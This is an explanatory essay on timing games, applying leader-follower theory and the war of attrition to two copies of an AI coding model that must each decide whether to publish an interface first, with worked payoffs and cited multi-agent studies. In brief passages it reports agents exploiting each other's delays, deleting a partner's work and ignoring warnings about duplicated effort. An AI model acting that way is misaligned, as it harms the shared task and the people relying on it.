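# When copies of an AI model can each wait for the other to move first

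## Two copies, one shared channel, and the choice to act or wait

In what game theorists call a timing game, players choose when to act as well as what to do. Firms play one when each could launch a product now or wait to see how a rival's launch goes, and drivers play one at a junction without signals. If every player would rather go second, they may all wait. AI systems now face this problem in a form that people rarely do, because both players can be sessions of the same model. Reasoning that leads one session to wait will probably lead the other to wait as well.

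Suppose two copies of a coding model are working on the same program. One writes the part that stores customer records, and the other writes the part that searches them. Each must publish an interface, which consists of the names, arguments and data formats that other code uses to call its part. The copies share a message channel, and in every period each copy either publishes or waits. The second to publish can read the first interface and adapt to it. If both publish in the same period, neither has seen the other's interface, and their work clashes.

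A copy that publishes first while the other watches gets the leader payoff, L = 3. A copy that publishes second, after reading the first interface, gets the follower payoff, F = 4. If they publish together, each gets the simultaneous payoff, S = 1. Each copy loses 0.1 for every period in which neither publishes.

| What happens in a period | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes, B waits and then adapts | 3 | 4 |
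| B publishes, A waits and then adapts | 4 | 3 |
| Both publish | 1 | 1 |
| Both wait | loses 0.1 and chooses again | loses 0.1 and chooses again |

If both copies wait three periods and A then publishes, A ends with 2.7 and B with 3.7. Because F is greater than L, each copy does better if the other goes first, which is called a second-mover advantage. The advantage here is 1, the same amount a copy loses by waiting ten periods.

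The figures are illustrative, but *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (2013) finds the same order, S below L below F, in a model of two firms that can each enter a market, when the market variable is low. Above a threshold, leading pays more than following, so a second-mover advantage can disappear as circumstances change.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two coding agents running on the same model separate tasks in one repository. In 70 of their 155 task pairs, the two pieces of code had to use a compatible interface. A typical failure is a lookup function that returns a list while the code calling it expects a dictionary. The two edits merge without a conflict but do not work together. On the 35 such pairs that Claude Opus 4.8 attempted, the combined code passed 57% of the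 time when the agents worked in parallel, unaware of each other, and 77% when one agent finished before the other began. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but in six further set-ups with open-weight models the average pass rate rose from 53% to 71%, and the gain was significant in all six.

These are success rates for the pair, so they support a low S but don't show which agent gains more from the order. There is less evidence on that question. Mediratta and colleagues found that when agents could see the edit history, the same agent on the same task passed more often if it moved last. This advantage came partly from the second agent deleting the first agent's work rather than adapting to it. In runs where the second agent deleted at least half of the lines the first had added, the first agent's own requirement passed 37% of the time, against 73% in the other runs.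 A leader may therefore lose its work altogether, a risk that the example's L = 3 leaves out.

### The terms of game theory

In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, as with sealed bids. In a sequential game, the later player sees the earlier move, as in chess. The distinction depends on what the players know and has little to do with when they move. A copy that publishes five minutes after the other, without having opened its messages, is still playing a simultaneous game. Copies often act before reading their messages. In the Claude Opus 4.8 runs with a message channel, Mediratta and colleagues found that the receiving agents left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% of the messages before making their own first edit.

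A dropped phone call illustrates the other terms. Each person can ring back or wait, and they reconnect only if exactly one of them rings.

- A best reply is the action that pays a player most, given what the other does. If she is ringing, his best reply is to wait.
- A Nash equilibrium, in the definition of the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, is a set of strategies each of which is a best reply to the rest. "She rings, he waits" is one, and so is the reverse.
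- A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. He might toss a coin and ring on heads.
- A symmetric equilibrium is a set of identical strategies from which no single player gains by departing alone. If reconnecting is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, two fair coin tosses form one: against a caller who rings half the time, ringing and waiting each succeed half the time.

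The coin tosses reconnect the call on only half of the attempts, while "she rings, he waits" works every time. But it gives the two people different roles, so they need a way to know who has which. They could follow the rule "whoever placed the original call rings back", since both remember who that was.

### Reasons to let the other go first

In the coding example, the copies mainly want their choices to match. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, studied firms that need compatible technical standards. If the firms do not talk and can only make irrevocable choices, they coordinate when one chooses first and the others follow. In the model, negotiating before anyone commits is slower, but it makes coordination more likely and gives better results even after accounting for the value of speed. Letting the firms negotiate while any of them may still act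 on its own works better than negotiation alone. Two copies with a channel are in this mixed position. They can use the channel to agree on the interface beforehand, or merely to watch for the other's move.

A player may also wait to avoid doing work that another player is about to do. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which two features touched overlapping code. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on 25% of them, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. One cause was duplicated work, which some agents continued despite their partners' warnings. Waiting prevents duplication but causes delay. In *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, Bolton and Farrell (1990) argue that parties without a central planner will suffer one or both of these problems. They conclude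 that parties should not be left to coordinate on their own when the matter is urgent and private information is of little importance. Two copies of one model often have much the same information, so they often fit that description when their task is urgent.

Fear of exploitation is another reason to wait. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms in a race that each would stop if it could trust its rival to stop too. The first firm to stop can't be sure its rival is the type that will follow, so each is tempted to "wait and verify" that the other has already stopped. Language models can behave in the way such a firm fears. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. As message delays grew,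 the agents began to exploit each other's slow responses without being told to, though very long delays reduced these cycles of exploitation.

Players who wait because they want to match, or to avoid duplicated effort, still want somebody to move, but a player who waits for fear of exploitation may prefer that nobody does. The coding example is one of the milder cases, since the leader's 3 is less than the follower's 4 but well above the 1 from a clash.

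### How the waiting can end

The worst case is deadlock, in which every player waits for another and nothing in the rules or the players' policies ends the waiting. *SyncPlan* (2026), a planning system for teams of language-model agents, detects deadlock by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for and searching for closed loops. Two copies waiting for each other form the smallest possible loop. When the system finds a loop, its coordinator gets the agents moving again by making a new plan, but two copies alone on a channel have no coordinator to do this.

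In simultaneous play, both copies stop waiting, or decide not to wait, in the same period. A shared channel offers little protection when their moves overlap. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three arrangements on nine scripted scenarios. One scenario succeeded without coordination, four succeeded with a system that warned agents of conflicts, and all nine succeeded with a planner that scheduled the edits in advance. The warnings worked as well as the planner when one edit followed another, but they achieved nothing when agents edited concurrently, because each warning arrived after the edit.

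The remaining possibility is that one copy eventually moves and the other follows, but both have lost time by waiting. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an extreme case at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Twenty agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file, using locks so that no two could claim the same one. They spent most of their time waiting, and their combined output fell to that of two or three agents. The agents were queueing for a lock, and nothing suggests that they hoped another would go first, so the case shows how much time waiting can waste but does not show a second-mover advantage.

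Which of these endings occurs depends heavily on the terminal rule, which determines what happens if nobody has moved by the end. The rule may force both players to act at once, impose a default outcome, or set no end at all. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a program with a default, in which two models discuss a medical diagnosis for a limited number of rounds and the program returns "unknown" if they still disagree. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, one session can ask to be notified when another next goes idle. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, if no notice comes within 12 hours, the program drops the request and tells the waiting session, which must then decide for itself what to do. The economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky used two periods in their models of timing, so players can wait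 only briefly. The war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and the one who gives way gets the smaller prize, needs no last period.

The amount an agent loses by waiting also matters, and it need not be fixed like the 0.1 in the example. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026), agents decide whether to join a task whose difficulty they can only estimate. Those who wait see who has already joined, but their own reward shrinks. The option to wait makes the group more efficient under some conditions but not others.

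Finally, one player has to move first, but two players that are identical in every respect, including their randomness, will do the same thing in every period. Whether copies of a model are ever that similar is a practical question.

### What makes two instances copies

A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. Two copies share weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds to any given text, but they need not share anything else. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate in a Claude Code agent team runs the lead session's model unless the user or a setting specifies another. Each teammate has its own name, mailbox and context window (the text that the model has before it), and starts with the lead's instructions but not the lead's conversation history. Separate sessions can also exchange messages through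 a feature that Anthropic (2026) released in early August. A session sends only text that it writes for the other, never its history or files, so neither copy may know how the other reached its view.

Differences in context can be enough to settle which copy goes first. *MPAC* (2026), which sets out a protocol for agents with different owners, describes a test with two Claude agents whose planned edits to a web application conflicted. One was acting as a security engineer and the other as a code quality engineer. In separate calls to the model, both concluded that the security fix should go first. This is a single demonstration, and the roles suggested the answer, a hint that two copies with identical instructions would not have had.

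A label such as "A" or "B" is a smaller difference because it changes no payoff, but both copies could follow a rule that refers to it. Latency, the time a message or reply takes, can separate the copies without any rule. If one copy's interface reaches the channel a second earlier, that copy becomes the leader, provided the other checks the channel before publishing.

The last source of difference is sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the program around it usually draws one at random. Two copies with different seeds, the numbers that start the random generator, can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, but the outputs may still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to the way servers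 group requests into batches, whose size varies with how many other people are using the server. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum.

Copies can still produce identical output. In the experiments of *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), requests sent one at a time, with no reuse of stored computation, repeated token for token. Even when rounding differs between copies, it rarely changes a firm decision. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that at temperature zero, rounding can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found it negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Two copies that are both almost certain to wait will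 therefore seldom diverge because of rounding at the moment of choosing. They may diverge earlier if each writes a long deliberation first, because one changed token can alter everything written after it.

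## Theory of two-period timing games

The basic theory of when to move applies to any two players, whether or not they are copies, and needs little more than L, F and S. It goes back to two models in Hamilton and Slutsky's *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, a 1988 working paper published in a journal in 1990. In both models, the two firms in a market (a duopoly) each make one decision, such as a price or an output, in one of two periods. In the observable delay game, the firms first announce when they will move and then decide at those times. In the action commitment game, there are no announcements, and a firm can move early only by fixing its decision without knowing whether its rival is also moving early.

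### Announcing when to move

In the observable delay game, the firms simultaneously announce "early" or "late", and each must keep to its announcement. Each then learns the other's announcement. If they named the same period, they decide simultaneously. Otherwise the early firm decides first, and the late firm sees that decision before making its own. The announcements take no time in the model, as Lambertini (1998) points out in *Time Consistency in Games of Timing*, so a late payoff is worth as much as an early one.

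| Payoffs (A, B) | B announces early | B announces late |
|---|---|---|
| A announces early | S, S | L, F |
| A announces late | F, L | S, S |

If B announces late, A chooses between L and S. If B announces early, A chooses between S and F.

Hamilton and Slutsky give a short proof that the leader's payoff, L, cannot be below the simultaneous-play payoff, S. A leader can always take the action it would have taken in simultaneous play. The follower's best reply is then its own simultaneous action, so the leader gets S. The leader will choose a different action only if that gives it a higher payoff. When L is strictly above S, the result depends on the follower's payoff, F.

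- If F is below S, announcing early pays more whatever the rival announces. Both firms announce early and play simultaneously.
- If F is above S, each firm wants to announce the opposite of its rival. There are two equilibria, one with each firm as leader, and in both of them both firms earn more than S.

When F is above S there is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each firm announces early with the same probability p. Announcing early then pays pS + (1 − p)L on average, and announcing late pays pF + (1 − p)S. The two are equal when

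p = (L − S) / [(L − S) + (F − S)].

### Quantities and prices

Suppose two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 30 minus their total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the rival produces q, a firm does best to produce (24 − q)/2. In simultaneous play both produce 8, the price is 14, and each earns S = 64. A leader that produces x can expect the follower to produce (24 − x)/2, which gives the leader a profit of x(24 − x)/2. This is highest at x = 12. The follower then produces 6 and the price is 12, so L = 72 and F = 36. Since F is below S, both firms announce early, and each earns 64.

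Now suppose the firms sell similar products and choose prices. A firm sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If the rival charges r, a firm does best to charge 3 + r/4. In simultaneous play both charge 4, and each earns S = 32. A leader does best to charge 4.29, and the follower replies with 4.07. The leader then earns L = 32.14 and the follower earns F = 33.15. Both firms gain from the higher prices, but the follower gains more because it undercuts the leader.

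Each firm would therefore rather follow, and both firms do better under either order than under simultaneous play. The game has two sequential equilibria, and the model does not determine which one the firms play. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm announces early with a probability of only 0.11, because it gains so little by leading. The firms set prices simultaneously about 80% of the time, nearly always because both announced late.

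When firms choose quantities, a follower cuts its output if the leader produces more, so the leader can expand at the follower's expense. When firms choose prices, a follower raises its price if the leader does, so the leader can bring about higher prices for both. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010) generalise this in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*. In games where both players' actions help each other or both harm each other, they find that the players move simultaneously if each one's best reply falls as the other does more. If both best replies rise, there are two equilibria, with a different player leading in each. If one player's best reply falls and the other's rises, the player whose best reply falls leads.

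When two players contribute to a public good, each contribution helps the other player but also lets the other contribute less. Each player therefore wants to be first to commit to a small contribution and leave more of the work to the other, so both move early instead of waiting.

Amir (1995) gave a counterexample in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games* showing that steadily rising or falling best replies do not by themselves determine the order of moves. Each player's payoff must also change in one direction as the other player does more. *Stackelberg versus Cournot Equilibrium* (1999) confirms that simultaneous play is the usual result when firms compete on quantity, and finds sequential play only under restrictive conditions on demand and costs.

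*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2003) describes a difficulty with identical firms, which is that both want the same role. Suppose the game has one symmetric equilibrium, and each firm's payoff either always rises or always falls as the other firm's choice increases. Then the follower's payoff F is either above the leader's payoff L or below the simultaneous-move payoff S. In the first case both firms want to go second, as with prices. In the second both want to go first, as with quantities.

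### Moving early without an announcement

In the action commitment game, each firm either fixes its decision in period 1 or waits. A firm that waits learns what its rival did in period 1 before deciding. If both wait, they decide simultaneously in period 2.

Hamilton and Slutsky found three equilibria without randomisation, as Matsumura (1995) recounts in *Essays in Oligopoly with Endogenous Sequencing*. In the quantity example, either firm may lead with 12 while the other waits, or both may produce 8 in the first period. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to wait can earn 72 instead of 64 by producing 12 immediately.

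They considered the equilibrium in which both firms produce 8 immediately less plausible, because waiting weakly dominates producing 8, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. If the rival produces 8 immediately or waits, a firm earns 64 whether it produces 8 immediately or waits. If the rival immediately produces some other amount, a firm that waited can adjust to it and earn more.

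With that equilibrium ruled out, one firm must lead and the other must follow. With binding announcements, both firms were predicted to move early in the same market. The prediction therefore depends on whether a firm knows its rival's timing when it chooses its output. It also doesn't specify which firm leads. If both firms try to lead by producing 12, the price falls to 6, which only covers the cost, so neither makes a profit. Santos-Pinto (2008) reports in *Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets* that simultaneous play is the most common result in laboratory experiments.

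Two copies on a channel are usually closer to this game than to the one with announcements. Publishing an interface fixes an action, while a message such as "I'll go first" binds nobody. Even publishing may commit a copy less than the model requires, since the copy can often edit its interface later. Matsumura raises the same doubt about firms, asking why a price leader couldn't change its price before the market opens. In Matsumura's model, a firm can lower a price it has announced but cannot raise it. When the products are substitutes and each firm's best price rises with its rival's, the only equilibrium gives the same prices as simultaneous play, because the leader can't commit to keeping its price high and so loses the benefit of leading.

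The sequential result also depends on having only two players. Matsumura found that when n firms choose quantities, at least n − 1 of them produce simultaneously in the first period.

### Games with two actions each

*Endogenizing the order of moves in matrix games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1993) extended the theory to games in which each player has only two actions. The table shows the results for four illustrative games and the coding example. Where simultaneous play has several equilibria, S is the payoff in the symmetric one. The last column lists the equilibria when players announce their timing, excluding any that involve randomisation.

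| Game | Payoffs | L | F | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, selfish players | Both cooperate: 3 each. Both defect: 1 each. One defects: 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | Timing makes no difference |
| Matching | Same choice: 1 each. Different choices: 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | One leads, and neither minds which |
| Task splitting | Different tasks: 2 for the better task, 1 for the other. Same task: 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | One leads, and each would rather lead |
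| Matching pennies | Winner gets 1, loser gets −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Both move late |
| Coding example | As in the first section | 3 | 4 | 1 | One leads, and each would rather follow |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish follower defects whatever the leader has done. The leader can't gain by cooperating, so it defects too. Hamilton and Slutsky show that timing doesn't change the payoffs whenever both players have a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best whatever the other does. Cooperating first can help only if the follower might reward it.

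The matching game could be a choice between two data formats that work equally well. If each player picks at random, they match half the time. If one goes first, the other can copy the choice and they always match. In the symmetric equilibrium of the announcement game, each announces early with probability 0.5. They then play in sequence half the time and match 75% of the time overall. If one format is the obvious choice to both, however, S is already 1 and neither player needs to lead.

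In the task-splitting game, both players want the better task, and whoever goes first takes it. The follower gets the worse task but still does better than in simultaneous play, where the players often choose the same task. F therefore lies between S and L. Von Stengel ruled out this ordering for duopolies with a single equilibrium, but simultaneous task splitting has several equilibria. In the symmetric equilibrium of the timing game, each player announces early with probability 0.8, so they choose simultaneously 68% of the time, usually because both tried to lead.

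In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whoever shows a coin first loses, because the follower sees it and picks the winning side. The proof that L is at least S fails here because simultaneous play relies on randomness, and tossing the coin does not help a leader if the follower sees how it landed. Both players therefore wait until the last period, when the rules force them to move.

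McAdams (2011) proves the same result in *Endogenous Timing of Moves in 2x2 Games* for a wider class of games in which each player's two best outcomes are the other's two worst. A leader gets its second-worst outcome, a follower gets one of its two best, and simultaneous play gives each player something in between. Other games with only a mixed equilibrium can have a leader. According to Hamilton and Slutsky, choosing when to move changes the payoffs in these games only if some pair of actions would give both players more than simultaneous play. Sequential play then produces that better result. Matching pennies has no such pair, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

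Whether players can observe each other's delay matters less in these games than it did when players chose quantities. Hamilton and Slutsky found a difference only when exactly one player has a dominant strategy. In an example from McAdams, the US Department of Energy and the defence research agency DARPA can each fund research on batteries or solar power. The department prefers to fund batteries whatever DARPA does, but it would most like DARPA to fund solar. DARPA wants to fund the same project as the department, preferably batteries.

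In simultaneous play, both agencies fund batteries. If the department could move first, it would fund solar because DARPA would follow, and the department prefers that outcome. When the agencies announce their timing, DARPA prevents this by announcing that it will move early. Without binding announcements, there is a second equilibrium in which the department funds solar immediately and DARPA waits, then funds solar too.

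Even players with identical interests may settle on the worse of two options. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) analyse such a case in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*. Two players each get 2 if they match on one option, 1 if they match on the other, and nothing if they differ. A player who moved first and was observed would choose the better option. Yet in the action commitment game, it is also an equilibrium for both players to choose the worse option in the first period. A player who expects the other to do this gets 1 by doing the same or by waiting, and 0 by choosing the better option.

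That equilibrium passes several standard tests of whether it would hold up if players sometimes made mistakes, because a player who fears confusion in the second period has reason to commit early. The game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each commits to the worse option at once with probability 8/15, commits to the better one at once with probability 1/15, and otherwise waits. The average payoff is 14/15, less than they would get by always matching on the worse option. Van Damme and Hurkens can justify the better outcome only with more restrictive definitions of equilibrium, suited to behaviour that develops gradually through adjustment.

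### The coding example over two periods

Suppose the coding example, with L = 3, F = 4 and S = 1, lasts two periods. If both copies wait in the first, they must publish together in the second, and waiting does not reduce payoffs. In two equilibria, one copy publishes in the first period while the other waits. The leader would get 1 instead of 3 if it also waited, and the follower would get 1 instead of 4 if it also published in the first period.

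If the copies cannot assign these roles, the symmetric equilibrium is the natural one to consider. Let each copy publish in the first period with probability p. A copy that publishes gets 1 if the other publishes too and 3 if the other waits, an average of 3 − 2p. A copy that waits gets 4 if the other publishes and 1 if the other waits too, an average of 1 + 3p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.4, where each copy's expected payoff is 2.2.

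| Outcome | Probability | Average payoff per copy |
|---|---|---|
| One publishes, the other adapts | 48% | 3.5 |
| Both publish in period 1 | 16% | 1 |
| Both wait and publish in period 2 | 36% | 1 |

The copies publish simultaneously 52% of the time, and each expects 1.3 less than the average it would get if one of them always led. Different payoffs could not improve the odds much, because when two players independently move early with the same probability, exactly one of them does so at most half the time. Restoring the 0.1 penalty for waiting only raises p from 0.40 to 0.41.

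The value of leading, L, matters more, and it would be lower if the follower sometimes deleted the leader's work. If L were 1.5 instead of 3, each copy would publish early with probability 0.14, and the two would publish simultaneously 76% of the time, nearly always in the second period after both had waited. If L fell below 1, neither copy would ever publish early.

A different terminal rule can also change the result. Suppose that if both copies wait, neither publishes and each gets a default payoff d. If d is below 3, each copy publishes early with probability (3 − d)/(6 − d). This probability is one half when d = 0 and one quarter when d = 2, in which case both copies wait 56% of the time. If d is above 3, waiting is better whatever the other copy does, so neither publishes. A high default payoff can therefore mean that neither copy does the work, even though the leader would get 3 and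 the follower 4 if one of them led.

### Choosing a leader when costs differ

Heinrich von Stackelberg, after whom economists name the leader-follower model, argued in 1934 that theory could not in general determine which of two firms would lead. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) answers the question for one version of the action commitment game, in which the firms choose quantities and one has lower costs than the other. Van Damme and Hurkens select between the two sequential equilibria by risk dominance, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion, which favours the equilibrium that is less risky for players unsure of what the other will do.

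In a game where two players have two actions each, the criterion compares how much each player would lose at each equilibrium if only that player departed from it. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger.

Suppose one firm's unit cost in the earlier quantity example falls from 6 to 3, and each firm can either commit to its best quantity as leader or wait. If the low-cost firm leads and the other waits, the low-cost firm earns 112.5, against 100 if it waited too. The high-cost firm earns 20.25 as follower and would lose 15.75 if it also tried to lead. Departing from this outcome would therefore leave the low-cost firm 12.5 worse off and the high-cost firm 36 worse off, and the product of these losses is 450. If the high-cost firm leads instead, the losses from departing are 6.13 for the high-cost firm and 45.56 for the low-cost firm,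 and their product is 279. The low-cost firm should therefore lead. It has more to gain from leading, and it would still earn 22.5 if both tried to lead.

This calculation leaves out the other quantities the firms might commit to, so van Damme and Hurkens also solved the full game. They used Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, which starts from uncertain beliefs and gradually adjusts them until the players' expectations agree. In the example, the high-cost firm initially believes its rival will commit with probability 0.38, and the low-cost firm believes its rival will commit with probability 0.21. Given these beliefs, the low-cost firm does best to commit and the high-cost firm does best to wait, which is already an equilibrium. When costs are closer together, both firms initially lean towards committing, and the high-cost firm is the first to switch to waiting.

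Van Damme and Hurkens report that the low-cost firm also leads when firms compete on price. If the cost difference is small, the high-cost firm earns more than its rival because it benefits from following, so the criterion can give the more efficient firm the worse role. The number of periods also affects which firm the criterion selects as leader. When firms compete on quantity, adding one more period in which they can commit makes the high-cost firm the leader, which van Damme and Hurkens took as a sign that the model does not suit longer games.

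The same calculation could settle the coding example if the copies' payoffs differed. Suppose copy A would get 3.5 from leading, while copy B would still get 3. The product is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 if A leads and 2 × 3 = 6 if B leads, so A should lead. This works only if both copies know that A gains more.

When the copies have identical payoffs, both products are 6 and the criterion selects neither copy. In the quantity example with equal costs, both products are 288. Van Damme and Hurkens did not solve the equal-cost case and remarked only that the tracing procedure must end in a symmetric mixed equilibrium. But Hamilton and Slutsky had argued that no equilibrium with random timing exists when demand is linear and costs are equal.

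### When waiting brings a gain

Later work on mixed equilibria supports Hamilton and Slutsky on this point. In *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game*, Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009) add a small cost of moving early to the action commitment game, which is equivalent to adding a small gain from waiting. For example, a firm that moves early might have to store its goods or miss new information about demand.

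Even a tiny cost removes the equilibrium in which both firms produce 8 at once, since either firm could wait, still produce 8, and save the cost. Earlier economists concluded that simultaneous play was fragile. Matsumura and colleagues show that a symmetric mixed equilibrium takes its place. If each firm moves early with probability q, the quantity example gives

cost of leading = 4(1 − q)²(2 + q) / (1 + 2q)².

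When the cost is zero, the only solution is q = 1, so both firms are certain to move early. This rules out the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens expected.

| Cost of leading | Probability of moving early | Output if early | Chance of simultaneous play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 8.4 | 64% |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 9.3 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 10.7 | 77% |

An early firm produces more than 8 because its rival may be waiting, but less than 12 because its rival may be moving early too. As the cost of leading approaches zero, the firms almost always produce in the first period, at quantities close to 8. As the cost approaches 8, which is L − S in this example, they almost always wait for the second period. When the cost is above 8, the only equilibrium is for both to wait. Simultaneous play is therefore likely when the cost of leading is either very small or large,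 but the firms wait for each other only when it is large.

Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer another explanation for frequent simultaneous play. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, they assume that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, and find that the equilibria with one leader then disappear. This assumption fits two copies of a model less well, because they have the same ability to reason.

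Matsumura and colleagues find a similar pattern when firms choose prices. In mixed equilibria, both firms almost always move in the first period when the cost of leading is close to zero, and almost always wait when it is just below L − S. In the price example, L − S is only 0.14, less than half a percent of either firm's profit. If the cost is slightly higher than that, both firms wait until the last period, although each would earn more by following a leader.

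## Theory of waiting contests with no fixed last period

The two-period games always end because the rules make any player who has waited act in period 2. The coding example, as first described, has no period in which a copy must act, which makes it a war of attrition. The copy that gives way by publishing first gets L = 3, and the other gets F = 4.

### Animals that try to outlast each other

The model comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), Maynard Smith considered contests in which two animals display at each other without fighting until one retreats. The animal that stays longer wins a prize worth v, such as a territory, and both animals lose more the longer the contest lasts.

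No fixed staying time can last in a population. If every animal stays for exactly the same time, one that stays slightly longer always wins. If that time costs more than half the prize, the animals lose on average, and one that retreats immediately also does better. Maynard Smith therefore looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that no rare alternative can outperform once the whole population uses it. In the strategy he found, each animal chooses its staying time at random from an exponential distribution with an average cost of v, the value of the prize. An animal that follows this rule is equally likely to retreat in the next minute however long it has already stayed. Because the contest ends when the first animal retreats, it costs each animal only v/2 on average. Each animal also wins v/2 on average, so its expected payoff is zero.

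Maynard Smith also asked whether an animal should signal how long it will stay. If animals could announce a time and the one with the shorter time had to leave, every animal would announce that it would stay forever. The model predicts that contests vary widely in length and that the eventual loser gives no sign beforehand that it will lose. Observations of Siamese fighting fish agreed fairly well with both predictions. Two copies that can message each other face the same problem, because either can write "I will wait as long as it takes" without giving anything up.

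Bishop and Cannings (1978) extended the model to more general prizes and costs, and found that a symmetric contest has at most one evolutionarily stable strategy. They considered only equilibria in which both players use the same strategy. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) let the players' strategies and payoffs differ, and worked out every equilibrium for contests with or without a deadline.

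### The rate at which each player gives way

Suppose time is continuous, so a player can act at any moment, and each player sees the other's move at once. Each player loses c per unit of time spent waiting. Player B gives way at rate h, meaning that if nobody has moved yet, it gives way in the next short interval dt with probability h × dt.

Player A can give way now and get L, or wait for dt and then give way. Waiting costs A an extra c × dt. It also brings a chance of h × dt that B gives way in the meantime, in which case A gets F instead of L. The two options are equally good when h × (F − L) = c, so

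h = c / (F − L).

A is willing to randomise only when B gives way at exactly the rate h. A would always wait if B's rate were any higher, and would give way immediately if it were any lower. The same reasoning applied to B fixes A's rate.

A is indifferent between all the times at which it might give way, including the very start, when giving way would get it L. So each player's expected payoff is L, the same as if it were sure to lead.

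Adding up the costs gives the same answer. If two players each give way at rate h, the first does so after (F − L)/(2c) on average, so each player's average waiting cost is (F − L)/2. Each player leads half the time and follows half the time, for an average payoff of L + (F − L)/2 before the waiting cost and L after it.

In the coding example, c is 0.1 and F − L is 1, so each copy gives way at a rate of 0.1 per period. The expected wait is 5 periods, which reduces each copy's average payoff by 0.5, from 3.5 to 3. About one contest in seven lasts longer than 10 periods.

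Each copy's expected payoff depends only on L. If the loss from each period of waiting doubled, the copies would give way twice as fast and lose the same total on average. If F rose from 4 to 5, the expected wait would double to 10 periods, and each copy would still expect a payoff of 3. If F stayed at 4 but L fell to 1.5 because followers sometimes deleted the leader's work, each copy would give way at a rate of 0.04, wait 12.5 periods on average, and expect a payoff of 1.5.

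In the general formula of Hendricks and colleagues, c is how fast the leader's payoff falls, so the formula also applies when waiting has no fixed charge. If all payoffs shrank by 1% per period instead, L would at first fall by 0.03 per period, and the copies would give way at rate 0.03.

### The coding example in separate periods

Copies of a model act in discrete periods rather than in continuous time. Each copy reads the channel, produces some text and then acts. A period is the time between reading and acting, during which a copy can't see what the other does.

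Let each copy publish with probability p in every period, and let V be what it expects at the start of a period. As in the two-period version, publishing is worth 3 − 2p on average, and waiting gives 4 if the other publishes. If the other waits too, the copy loses 0.1 and faces the same situation again, which is worth V − 0.1. In equilibrium both options are worth V, so

3 − 2p = 4p + (1 − p)(3 − 2p − 0.1).

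This simplifies to 2p² + 1.1p − 0.1 = 0, and the positive solution is p = 0.079. Play lasts 6.6 periods on average, including the period in which a copy publishes. About 4% of games end with both copies publishing at once. Each copy's expected payoff is 2.84, slightly less than the 3 in continuous time because the copies sometimes publish simultaneously.

Changing the length of the blind interval changes the number of clashes. The table keeps the cost of waiting at 0.1 per original period.

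| Interval between chances to act | Each copy's chance of publishing | Games that end in a clash | Average wait, in original periods | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a period | 0.010 | 0.5% | 5.1 | 2.98 |
| One period | 0.079 | 4% | 5.6 | 2.84 |
| Ten periods | 0.37 | 22% | 6.7 | 2.27 |

Copies therefore lose mainly time if they check the channel often, but they also clash a good deal if they check it rarely. Hendricks and colleagues make the same point more generally. When time is divided into separate periods, the equilibria depend heavily on what happens in a tie, whereas in continuous time ties have zero probability.

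These equilibrium figures assume that each copy maximizes its own payoff. Maynard Smith observed that a group would do best if its members waited only a very short random time, and two copies that choose one rule for both would likewise gain by publishing sooner.

### Equilibria in which one player gives way immediately

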